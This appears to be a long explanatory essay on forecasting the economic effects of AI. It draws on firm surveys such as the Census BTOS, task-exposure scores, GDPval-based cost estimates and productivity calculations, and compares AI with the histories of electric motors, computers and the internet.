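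Adoption rates were highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50% to 60%. Most adopters made limited use of AI, with 57% using it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and the least common were production, distribution and purchasing. In firms whose workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing and editing (85% of these firms), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Of these firms, 65% used it for three tasks or fewer.

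Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment, which is more than the share of firms that said they used it in a business function. According to TinyFish's summary of the paper, the business and its workers both used AI in 14.4% of firms, only the workers did in 6.8%, and only the business did in 2.5%. The mismatch arises partly because the question about workers covers six months and the one about the firm covers two weeks. Still, the firms where only workers used AI are a plausible source of new adopters, and if half of them adopted it formally, the national rate would rise by more than three points. Firms expected the rate to increase from 18% to 22% within six months.

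The Census figure of 41% matches the share of workers who reported using generative AI at work in the Real-Time Population Survey. It ought to be well above that share, because it counts everyone at a firm where at least some workers use AI. The match suggests that managers overlook some of their employees' use, or that people who answer online surveys use AI more than other workers.

Two thirds of the firms used AI only to help employees with their tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. The supplement repeated a question from two years earlier on how AI had affected total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, compared with 2.3% and 2.0% in 2025–26 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Only firms that used AI in at least one function answered these questions.

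In regressions, Bonney and colleagues also found that firms tended to perform better commercially when they used AI in more functions and tasks and had invested more in putting it to use. Firms with wider use across functions and more investment were also more likely to report job cuts due to AI. After accounting for those two factors, workers' use of AI in their tasks had no significant link to cuts. A forecaster interested in jobs might therefore do better to count firms that are reorganising around AI than firms whose staff use a chatbot, though only 2% of firms reported cuts, so the evidence comes from a small group.

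None of this shows that AI caused the better performance. A successful firm has more money to spend on AI, and BTOS measures performance through managers' own answers. Jarmin says it is difficult to attribute causal effects to AI using BTOS and other surveys.

### A series with two breaks

BTOS put AI use at 3.7% of firms in September 2023 and at about 10% two years later. In November 2025 it jumped to 17.3% because the Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions".

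Critics had complained about the old question for some time. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* calls the old estimates implausibly low, though Ramp, which handles companies' spending, has an interest in promoting its own adoption index. Economists without that interest also criticize the wording. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick and four colleagues compared BTOS with a European survey that asks about eight specific AI technologies, used for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was about five times the share using it in production. The old BTOS question would have missed a marketing department that drafts its advertisements with ChatGPT.

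Their comparison also raises doubts about the new question. If the European pattern held in the United States, the old BTOS figure for early 2025, about 7%, would have implied that 34% of firms used AI for some purpose, twice what the new wording found several months later. Bick and colleagues suspect that a single general question with a few examples still misses many uses, noting that more firms report using AI when the Census supplements list possible uses one by one. Alternatively, the European pattern may not apply to American firms.

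The break in the series is a bigger problem for forecasters than the level. The federal shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so the Bureau has no data for the three periods just before the new question began. Multiplying the old series by 1.7 to join it to the new one works for the national rate but not for individual industries. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The same adjustment would raise manufacturing's old rate from roughly 5% to 8%, but the new question gave about 12%. It is safest to fit the curve to each series separately, although this leaves only a year of data under the broader wording.

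The Census Bureau publishes its survey wording and the date of each change, so anyone can allow for the changes. According to its *Non-Substantive Change Request*, the Bureau settled the content of the supplement only after cognitive testing, which checks how respondents understand the questions. Usage logs also have breaks in comparability, and outsiders may not learn of one until the supplier's next report.

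A second change came in October 2026, when the Bureau began asking whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, because an executive order requires the new name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The latest figures suggest that the new name has had little effect on the measured rate so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census releases, gives 24.6% of firms for the last survey with the old name, 24.2% for the next and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The 0.4-point dip is well within the usual variation, since in February the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys with identical wording.

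That fluctuation is one reason Allen averages four surveys at a time. Successive surveys go to different panels, so some of the change between them comes from asking different firms. Averaged over six surveys, AI use in early October 2026 ranged from 21% at firms with five to nine employees to 41% at firms with 250 or more. Industries differ even more. In May 2026, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at about 40% in information and 14% in retail. The samples for single industries are small, and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, estimates their standard errors at one to three points, so a change of a few points in one industry over a few months may be only noise. Goldschlag also found that firms' six-month plans had tracked their later use well.

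### Who answers, and what they know

Whether a survey represents the whole economy depends on who replies, and only about one firm in ten answered the Census supplement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, and 15% of the users reply but only 10% of the others, perhaps because people interested in AI are more willing to answer questions about it. The Census Bureau would receive 30 yeses and 80 noes and estimate that 27% of firms use AI, when the true rate is 20%.

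If AI users are more or less likely to reply than other firms, the Bureau's weights correct for the difference only where it follows from a firm's state, industry or size. The largest size group starts at 20 employees, so it includes both firms with 25 workers and firms with 25,000. According to the Bureau's methodology, the published standard errors don't cover such bias. A steady bias would distort the estimated level of adoption more than its direction. But if AI users became more or less likely to reply over time, a forecaster could mistake that for a change in adoption.

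Surveys of workers give some reason to worry because they can disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks three series on generative AI at work. In its November update, two of them, from Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey, were rising towards 50%, while the third had fallen. All three survey national samples of workers, so the disagreement must come from the samples, the questions or noise.

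In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the 18%, which lowers the rate slightly. If their firms used AI as often as the rest, the true rate was about 20%, and if all their firms used it, the rate was still under 29%. Allen concludes that these "don't know" answers are probably not the main reason the surveys differ. The estimates don't account for respondents who wrongly believe that nobody at their firm uses AI, and early workplace surveys found quite a lot of use that managers hadn't approved or didn't know about.

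Allen also considers social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, when companies were worried about security, employees may have kept quiet about using it. Executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. If so, the bias has gone from understating AI use to overstating it, and some of the measured growth since 2023 reflects a greater willingness to report use, though nobody has measured how much. Executives in the Atlanta survey seem the most exposed to this pressure, and workers who answer online questionnaires about their own tasks seem less exposed. Forecasters can partly guard against the bias by checking whether the two groups' answers move together, as *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) did when it compared what executives and employees expect of AI.

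### How much depth a survey can measure

Surveys do measure depth of use, in units that people can report, such as days and hours. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives reported using it for up to an hour a week, the most common answer, and another 29% reported one to five hours. Repeating such questions shows whether use is becoming routine. Daily use at work grew by 32% in the year to November 2025, about as fast as overall use, so the typical user was not using AI much more regularly.

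The task questions go further because they include workers who do a task without AI. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, at least a fifth of workers use AI in over 80% of occupations and for over 40% of tasks. The share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. These figures cover every supplier's products and show that most tasks still have many non-users who could adopt AI.

Surveys still miss differences in how much people do with AI, because they count both someone who asks a chatbot one question a day and an engineer running several agents as daily users. In early 2026, when token use was accelerating among all of OpenAI's enterprise customers, the BTOS rate rose only from 18.2% in the first survey of January to 19.1% in late March. Ignoring the logs that winter would not have hurt a forecast of the number of firms using AI, but it would have made a forecast of the demand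 for data centres miss the acceleration.

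## The case for forecasting from what AI can do and what it costs

Logs and surveys count uses of AI that have already happened. Economists who start from tasks ask what AI can do well enough, and whether using it costs less than paying a person. Firms won't keep using AI for work it does badly or at a loss, so its abilities and cost limit how far it can spread, whatever its first customers do with it. Economists can also assess these limits before AI is widely used. Past technologies took years or decades to get from invention to general use, which is why Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, call usage and adoption figures lagging indicators.

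Early usage can also mislead forecasters. A forecaster with only Anthropic's API records for August 2025, in which computing tasks far outnumbered office work, might expect AI to remain mainly a programmers' tool. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Arnon puts 63% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs within AI's reach, and 76% in office and administrative jobs. If that is right, AI use in offices still has much growth to come, which would have been hard to predict from the 2025 logs.

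### Scoring tasks

Most such figures go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which raters sorted 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database into three groups. A task is E0 if a language model would save little time or would lower the quality. It is E1 if a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half, at a quality the recipient would accept as equal. It is E2 if the chatbot alone could not do that but software built around the model could.

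An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks in E1 plus none, half or all of the share in E2, depending on the measure. A job with ten equally important tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, has an exposure of 20%, 40% or 60%. The human raters' averages across all occupations were 14%, 30% and 46%. This threefold range comes entirely from how the measures count E2 tasks, which require software that mostly did not exist in 2023.

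People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a chatbot alone could speed up a task, but each judged that it could for only about 15% of tasks, so random ratings at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. On the broadest measure, they agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with 50% expected by chance. Eloundou and colleagues had also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to the human ones, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment.

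The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of jobs. They mostly scored general activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to both an online merchant, who needs only a computer, and a casino cashier, who counts out the money. Barbers were rated fairly exposed because the scores ignore how much each task matters to the job.

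### Grading finished work

GDPval tests what AI can do instead of relying on raters' guesses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 mostly digital occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's finished work with a professional's, without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

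This is stronger evidence than a score on a rubric, but it covers a narrower range of work. The tasks exclude physical labour, dealing with colleagues and anything that depends on a firm's private software. The instructions also include details that most bosses leave unsaid. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

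An appendix to *GDPval* (2025) turns these results into costs. The average task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361. GPT-5 did it 474 times more cheaply, for less than a dollar. But an expert then has to check the result, which takes 109 minutes and costs $86, and has to do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's cost, R the cost of review, H the cost of the human doing the task, and w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, the expected cost of trying the model once is:

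M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the cost was about $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. That is a saving of 15%, down from a 474-fold cost advantage.

The formula also gives a threshold for adoption. Trying the model first saves money only if w × H is greater than M + R, which here requires w to exceed about 24%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 12.5%, was well below that, and trying it first would have made the average task 11% more expensive. Its o4-mini, at 29.1%, was just above the threshold. A firm that tested GPT-4o on this kind of work and gave up made the right decision, and its absence from the logs was not evidence of what it would do with a better model. A forecaster who tracked w could have seen that models were approaching the threshold.

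The value of w has since risen considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model wins or ties 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Changing only w to that figure lowers the expected cost to about $141, a saving of 61%. A perfect model would save 76%, because checking its work would still cost $86. Token prices hardly matter. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so using 100,000 of them on a task would add $5. Further savings on tasks like these depend mostly on how much less checking firms are willing to do.

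The formula leaves out the risk of serious errors. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and one such failure could cost more than the model saves over many tasks. On the other hand, the formula understates savings by counting the cost of checking the model's work but not the professional's, which firms also check.

GDPval is also becoming less useful for this purpose. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs the same tasks on the newest models but ranks them against one another instead of against professionals. Scores in such a ranking can keep rising after models overtake people, but they no longer provide a value for w.

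### From tasks to the whole economy

To get from tasks to national productivity, economists mostly use a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy uses $100 of labour and equipment to produce $100 of output, and $5 of that goes on processing invoices. AI cuts the cost of processing them by 20%, saving $1. The economy can now produce what it did before with $99 of inputs, and the spare dollar's worth of labour and equipment can produce about a dollar's worth of something else. Total factor productivity has risen by about 1%, which is 5% times 20%. In general:

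gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The rule is an approximation for small changes in an economy where prices are close to costs. It breaks down if AI makes a task so cheap that people buy far more of it, because the task's share of output then changes. It also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the next ten years. The steps are short enough to check by hand:

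1. Tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of output, based on Eloundou and colleagues' scores.
2. AI will be worth using for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of output.
3. In early experiments AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

That productivity gain is for the whole decade and works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, GDP would rise by closer to 1%, partly because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu thinks even the productivity estimate may be too high, since the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, he puts the gain at less than 0.53%.

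Each step in this calculation is reasonable, but each is uncertain by at least a factor of two, and the errors multiply. Doubling the exposed share, the share worth automating and the saving raises the result from 0.66% to 5.3%. Most of the disagreement between published forecasts comes from different assumptions about inputs like these.

Arnon's exposed share is 40%, twice Acemoglu's, although both start from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into E0, E1 and E2, and also into five grades by how much of each task AI could do unaided. They gave the middle grade, which covers 50% to 90% of the task, a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu reads the 0.5 as half of the work and leaves these tasks out. Arnon uses the definition, so he includes them and counts each as 70% exposed. He also gives the next grade up a weight of 95%, where Acemoglu uses 75%. Arnon's reading seems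 closer to what the grades mean, and it doubles the estimate without any disagreement about AI itself.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD changed the other two factors in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. They assume a gain of 30% on each affected task and drop Acemoglu's discount for labour's share. They count the whole gain as a saving on total cost, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also ties up the computer and the office for less time. They replace his 23% with the projected share of firms that will have adopted AI in their core business by 2034, which for the United States is between 30% and about 60%.

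The table puts the estimates into the same form. The Penn Wharton rows use Acemoglu's labour share, and the OECD row is an illustration in which half of all output is exposed and adoption rises by 55 percentage points.

| Estimate | Share of output affected | Saving on total cost | Productivity gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton, current tools | 40% × 23% = 9.2% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
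| Penn Wharton, later decades | 15% | 21.3% | 3.2% |
| OECD method, fast adoption, ten years | 50% × 55% = 27.5% | 30% | 8.3% |

Arnon's published long-run gain is slightly larger, 3.7% by 2075, because the industries most exposed to AI grow faster and come to make up more of the economy. Goldman Sachs's even larger forecast of 7% more global GDP in ten years, which MIT Sloan cites, would follow from the same rule if AI affected 35% of output and cut costs there by 20%.

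Experiments do not settle which saving a forecast should use. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller in studies of firms that adopted AI on their own. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks. These findings suggest that a 30% saving is too high for ordinary work, though most of the experiments used models that are now several generations old.

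### Where the dates come from

Multiplying the share by the saving gives the long-run gain but not when it will arrive. To estimate the timing, Arnon multiplies that gain by an adoption rate for each year. He bases the rate on the pattern shared by four earlier technologies, each dated from its first mass-market product: the personal computer (1981), the web browser (1995), cloud computing (2006) and the smartphone (2007). For AI, he counts from 2022, with ChatGPT. Between 40% and 50% of workers were using each earlier technology at work by the end of its first decade, after which adoption slowed sharply.

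In this forecast, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then less each year as fewer tasks remain. This raises the level of productivity by 1.5% by 2035.

AI's peak contribution to annual growth depends almost entirely on the borrowed adoption curve. If the long-run gain is 3% and adoption rises from 30% to 40% in a year, AI adds 0.3 points to that year's growth. If adoption rises by only five points, AI adds 0.15 points, half as much, even though the long-run gain is the same.

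Another problem is that the earlier curves mostly count workers who used a technology at all, while the calculation needs the share of worthwhile tasks that firms do with AI. The share of workers can be much higher than the share of tasks, since most workers who use generative AI for their jobs don't use it every day. Arnon's method therefore probably predicts the gains too early, unless AI spreads faster than the technologies he took the curve from, as its first two years suggested it might.

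Filippucci and colleagues partly avoid this by counting only firms that use AI systematically in their core functions. They also use three adoption speeds instead of one, based on electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast). They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over the decade, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. Adoption speed explains only part of these ranges, because the slow case also assumes the AI of 2023, while the faster cases assume better software around it. The OECD's earlier *Miracle or myth* (2024) put the American figure at 0.4 to 0.9 points. The newest version, *AI meets trade* by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, runs the gains through a model of world trade and estimates that income per head grows by an extra 0.1 to 0.95 points a year, depending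 on the country.

So the speed in both forecasts comes from history, not from the exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues said in 2023 that they were not predicting when firms would adopt AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures in general because they assess whether AI could do a task but leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how likely firms are to use it and how quickly, though the scores do fairly well at showing where people take it up first.

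### A ceiling that moves

Forecasters who start from tasks can accept that criticism and still say that a forecast needs an upper limit, which early usage data cannot supply. But their limit is out of date, because Eloundou and colleagues' raters had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. On GDPval, the share of work that experts preferred to a professional's rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 now matches or beats the professional on 84.9% of tasks. For work done at a computer, the raters' 2023 scores are probably closer to a lower limit than an upper one.

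The 23% figure is weaker still, because Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for computer vision, the software that inspects images, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for a single task. Acemoglu applied it to language models, and Arnon did the same but raised it gradually over two decades. But a company that already pays for a chatbot can try it on another task for almost nothing. Whether the result is worth having depends on the cost of checking it, which nobody has measured across the economy.

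An advantage of this method is that forecasters can update its inputs. Replacing only Acemoglu's 27% labour saving with the 61% from the GDPval calculation raises his estimate from 0.66% to 1.5%. GDPval's tasks are tidier than most, so 61% is probably too high for everyday work. But a forecaster can see exactly which number to dispute, which is hard to do with a curve fitted to token counts. Usage logs can help check these numbers. For example, raters were wrong to score a task as unexposed if thousands of firms regularly pay for AI to do it.

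Updating these factors would not capture the effects that the calculation leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the channels that could matter most. Arnon lists his own omissions, including new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation. The last is the most serious. In his model, AI makes the economy permanently larger, but growth returns almost to its old rate once firms have finished adopting it. Growth need not slow like that if AI also speeds up research. This possibility is no longer remote, since OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra together with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Neither exposure scores nor Hulten's theorem accounts for faster research.

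## The case for forecasting from electricity, computers and the internet

The OECD and Penn Wharton forecasts both take their adoption speeds from earlier technologies. A forecaster can go further and base the whole forecast on the histories of electricity, computers and the internet. Those histories cover decades, while data on generative AI cover about four years.

Firms took up the easiest uses of electricity, computers and the internet first, often quickly. Many rebuilt their work around the technology only later, and the largest productivity gains came with that rebuilding. If AI follows the same order, the number of users will grow much faster than output for years, and forecasts that convert users directly into output will predict the gains too early.

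### Electric motors and the surge of the 1920s

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in the early 1880s. Devine compiled the horsepower available to drive factory machinery, and the part of it that came from motors, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The table shows the motors' share alongside productivity figures from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), with 1899 set at 100.

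| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1879 | 0% | 68 | 143 |
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from being rare to being the main source of factory power, and output per hour rose by 28%. It had risen by 46% in the previous twenty years, when factories had almost no motors. Output per unit of capital fell throughout. In the 1920s, motors' share of factory power rose by another 25 percentage points and output per hour rose by 72%.

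A forecaster in 1919 could have predicted the spread of electric motors perfectly and still badly underestimated productivity growth in the 1920s. Over the previous two decades, output per hour had risen by about 0.6% for each percentage point increase in electric motors' share of power. At that rate, another 25 points would have implied a gain of about 15% for the 1920s, roughly a fifth of the actual gain.

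Total factor productivity followed the same pattern. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that it grew less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few exceptional industries can't explain the surge.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

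A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of the building along the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the sequence of work.

The first manufacturers to electrify often replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system. Other manufacturers used group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts, became the most common arrangement only after the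 First World War.

Unit drive's energy savings were small relative to total costs. At the US Government Printing Office, 13 presses with their own motors used 12% less electricity per impression than the same presses driven as a group. Energy made up between about 0.5% and 3% of manufacturers' production costs, so this saving would have cut total costs by less than 0.4%. Factories gained more from better layouts. Managers could place machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and alter one department without stopping the others. The Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area, and its pressroom's output rose by 15%.

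Engineers knew most of this long before the 1920s. They were debating unit drive at technical meetings in 1895, and by 1904 most expected it to prevail for large machines. But an owner whose steam engine and shafts still worked had little reason to scrap them, and adding motors to an old plant captured only part of the benefit. Machine tools also had to change, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Cheap power from utilities became widely available only after about 1914, when rates fell substantially in real terms. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new single-storey factories designed around motors.

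David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. The First World War and then US legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers had a strong reason to economise on labour just as the new factories made it easier. They also began to keep workers longer and hire more selectively, often preferring people who had been to high school.

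Britain shows how much this second set of changes could matter. By the end of the 1930s British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914. David and Wright suspect that weaker schooling and training, and managers with less experience of high wages, held Britain back. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the British period includes the Depression and American growth fell to about 2% a year after 1929. Still, the two countries got different productivity gains from similar levels of adoption, so forecasts that apply one country's gains to another may be unreliable.

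### Whether the delay was unavoidable

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) measures the effects of electrification within individual factories, which national totals can't show. It uses state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify, so Damron compared the change at each mill after it electrified with the change at mills that hadn't switched. Electrifying raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than those that kept steam or water power alongside it, but this is weaker evidence because it compares different mills.

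In other industries, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than the rest. The gap was smaller when Damron followed the same factories from 1915 to 1920. Damron argues this was because an established plant couldn't get the full benefit without a substantial redesign or a new building. Part of the original gap may also have come from better factories choosing electricity.

Even if every factory in the country had switched in 1919 and gained 10%, as the cotton mills did, that would explain only a small part of the 72% rise in output per hour. New factories, new layouts and the changes in the labour market must account for the rest. Earlier studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of the 1920s growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity to electrification.

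*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) challenges the story of a long delay more directly. It argues that electricity was slow to raise national productivity mainly because most places lacked cheap power. It compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, both in urban counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties further away. If cheap electricity raised productivity quickly, the heavy users should have pulled ahead sooner near the plants.

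Productivity grew faster in energy-intensive industries near hydropower plants, and the effect was already visible in 1900. By 1920, being near hydropower had added about 10% to the productivity growth of an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use, relative to one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries near the plants also had more equipment per worker and a different mix of jobs, so reorganisation didn't always take decades. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without accounting for location, they found the familiar long lag between electrification and productivity gains.

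If they are right, some of the forty-year delay was a wait for power lines, and that part is a poor guide to how fast a technology spreads when any firm with an internet connection can rent it. But they found a difference of about 10% between industries, and the productivity surge of the 1920s was many times larger. Both findings can be explained if cheap access brought quick, moderate gains and the redesign of whole factories brought the large ones later.

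### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

Paul David offered electricity as the explanation in *Computer and Dynamo* and in a better-known short paper of 1990. The dynamo, or electric generator, had spread for decades before it showed up in productivity, so he argued that it was too early to be disappointed with the computer. Later figures supported this reading. Computers provided only about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979 and about 18% by the early 1990s, so most of the growth was very recent when Solow made his remark.

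*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) looked for the missing gains inside firms, using data on 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. It related growth in each company's computer stock to growth in its output over one year and over five to seven years. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as expected from their cost. Over the longer periods, they contributed up to five times as much. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, covered about 600 firms and put the longer-period contribution at two to five times the one-year contribution.

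For example, suppose computers account for 1% of a firm's costs and the firm increases its stock of them by 10%. A normal return would raise output by 0.1%, while five times the normal return would eventually raise it by 0.5%. That is far more than the computers alone would explain, so something else must have grown alongside them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt point to slow and expensive changes in how the firms were organised. Economists later developed this idea into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips or stalls before it rises.

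Measurement error is another possible explanation for part of the result. Over one year, errors in the records of a firm's computers can be as large as the true change, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. Over seven years the true change is much larger than the errors, so the estimate rises even if the real effect hasn't. Under either explanation, a forecaster who tests AI's effect on output over a single year is likely to underestimate it.

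Soon after the period Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, the gains appeared in the national statistics. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over roughly the next decade. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that the use of information technology and the more efficient production of computers explained about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, although firms kept buying computers. Forecasts that extended either the slow growth before 1995 or the surge that followed would have been wrong.

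The share of employed adults who used a computer at work, which Goldschlag gives for comparison with AI, rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. So the surge came as the share approached half, and the earlier surge came soon after motors passed half of factory power. If this pattern were a rule, we would expect a surge about now, because two of the three surveys of generative AI at work are approaching 50%.

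I would be wary of the rule because, as David and Wright argue, a statistical resemblance between two technologies seldom means the same causes are at work. They use electricity to show that delay is normal but refuse to use it to predict the path of computers, which also depends on business and policy decisions nobody has made yet. The computer and electricity figures also measure different things. The computer figure is a share of workers, any of whom might have used a computer for ten minutes a day, while the electricity figure is a share of all the power driving the machines.

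### The internet in 2000

The internet spread through business faster than motors or computers had. *City or Country* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2004) summarises a census of business internet use at the end of 2000, about five years after the internet opened fully to commerce. The full study, *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002), covers 86,879 business sites with more than 100 employees, weighted to represent all sites of that size, which employ about two thirds of the US workforce.

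They counted two kinds of use separately. Basic use, which they called participation, meant email, web browsing and sharing documents. Advanced use, or enhancement, meant changing how the business operated, for instance by trading electronically with suppliers or running internal systems over internet technology. They found basic use at 88.6% of sites and advanced use at 12.6%.

A survey of basic internet use would have shown adoption nearly complete among large workplaces, but seven out of eight had not started using the internet in the ways more likely to affect productivity. The rates of both basic and advanced use would probably have been lower with small firms included, since Forman and colleagues note that very small sites rarely made advanced investments.

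Forman and colleagues explain the gap by the cost of co-invention, the economists' term for adapting a technology to a firm's own needs. Anyone could install email, but a company that wanted to take orders online had to connect its website to its stock and billing systems, secure the connection, and change how its staff handled orders. Many firms hired outside specialists to do this. Geographic differences support the explanation. Among sites in the same industry, basic use was slightly more common in rural areas than in cities, while advanced use was slightly more common in cities, where the specialists were.

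Their data cover a single point in time, so they don't show how long the other seven eighths took to catch up or what the advanced users gained. They do show that a technology can reach nearly every large workplace within a few years while most workplaces still don't use it in advanced ways.

### When a technology arrives and how far it goes

Diego Comin and several co-authors have tried to separate breadth from depth over two centuries and across most of the world. In 2010, Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. They estimated when each technology arrived in each country and how intensively the country came to use it.

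Old records often show only how much of a technology was in use, and a country might have few telephones because it got them late or because it never wanted many. Comin and Hobijn used the shape of the growth curve to tell these cases apart. If two countries each have ten telephones per hundred people, a number that doubles every few years suggests telephones came recently, while one that has barely grown for a generation suggests they came long ago. On average, countries adopted the technologies they studied about 45 years after invention, and the lag was much shorter for newer technologies.

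A later study by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been getting new technologies with ever shorter delays compared with rich ones, while the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has widened. In their model, these two trends account for most of the growing difference in income between rich and poor countries. Quick arrival hasn't guaranteed intensive use, and in recent generations rich and poor countries have differed mainly in intensity of use.

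The same gap exists within companies. In a 1963 study of how American railroads replaced steam locomotives with diesels, the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how long each railroad took to go from 10% diesel to 90%. Some took three or four years, and others more than a decade. Railroads converted faster when diesels promised higher returns, and late starters tended to convert faster than early ones. A forecaster who counted a railroad as an adopter when it bought its first diesel would have missed most of this variation.

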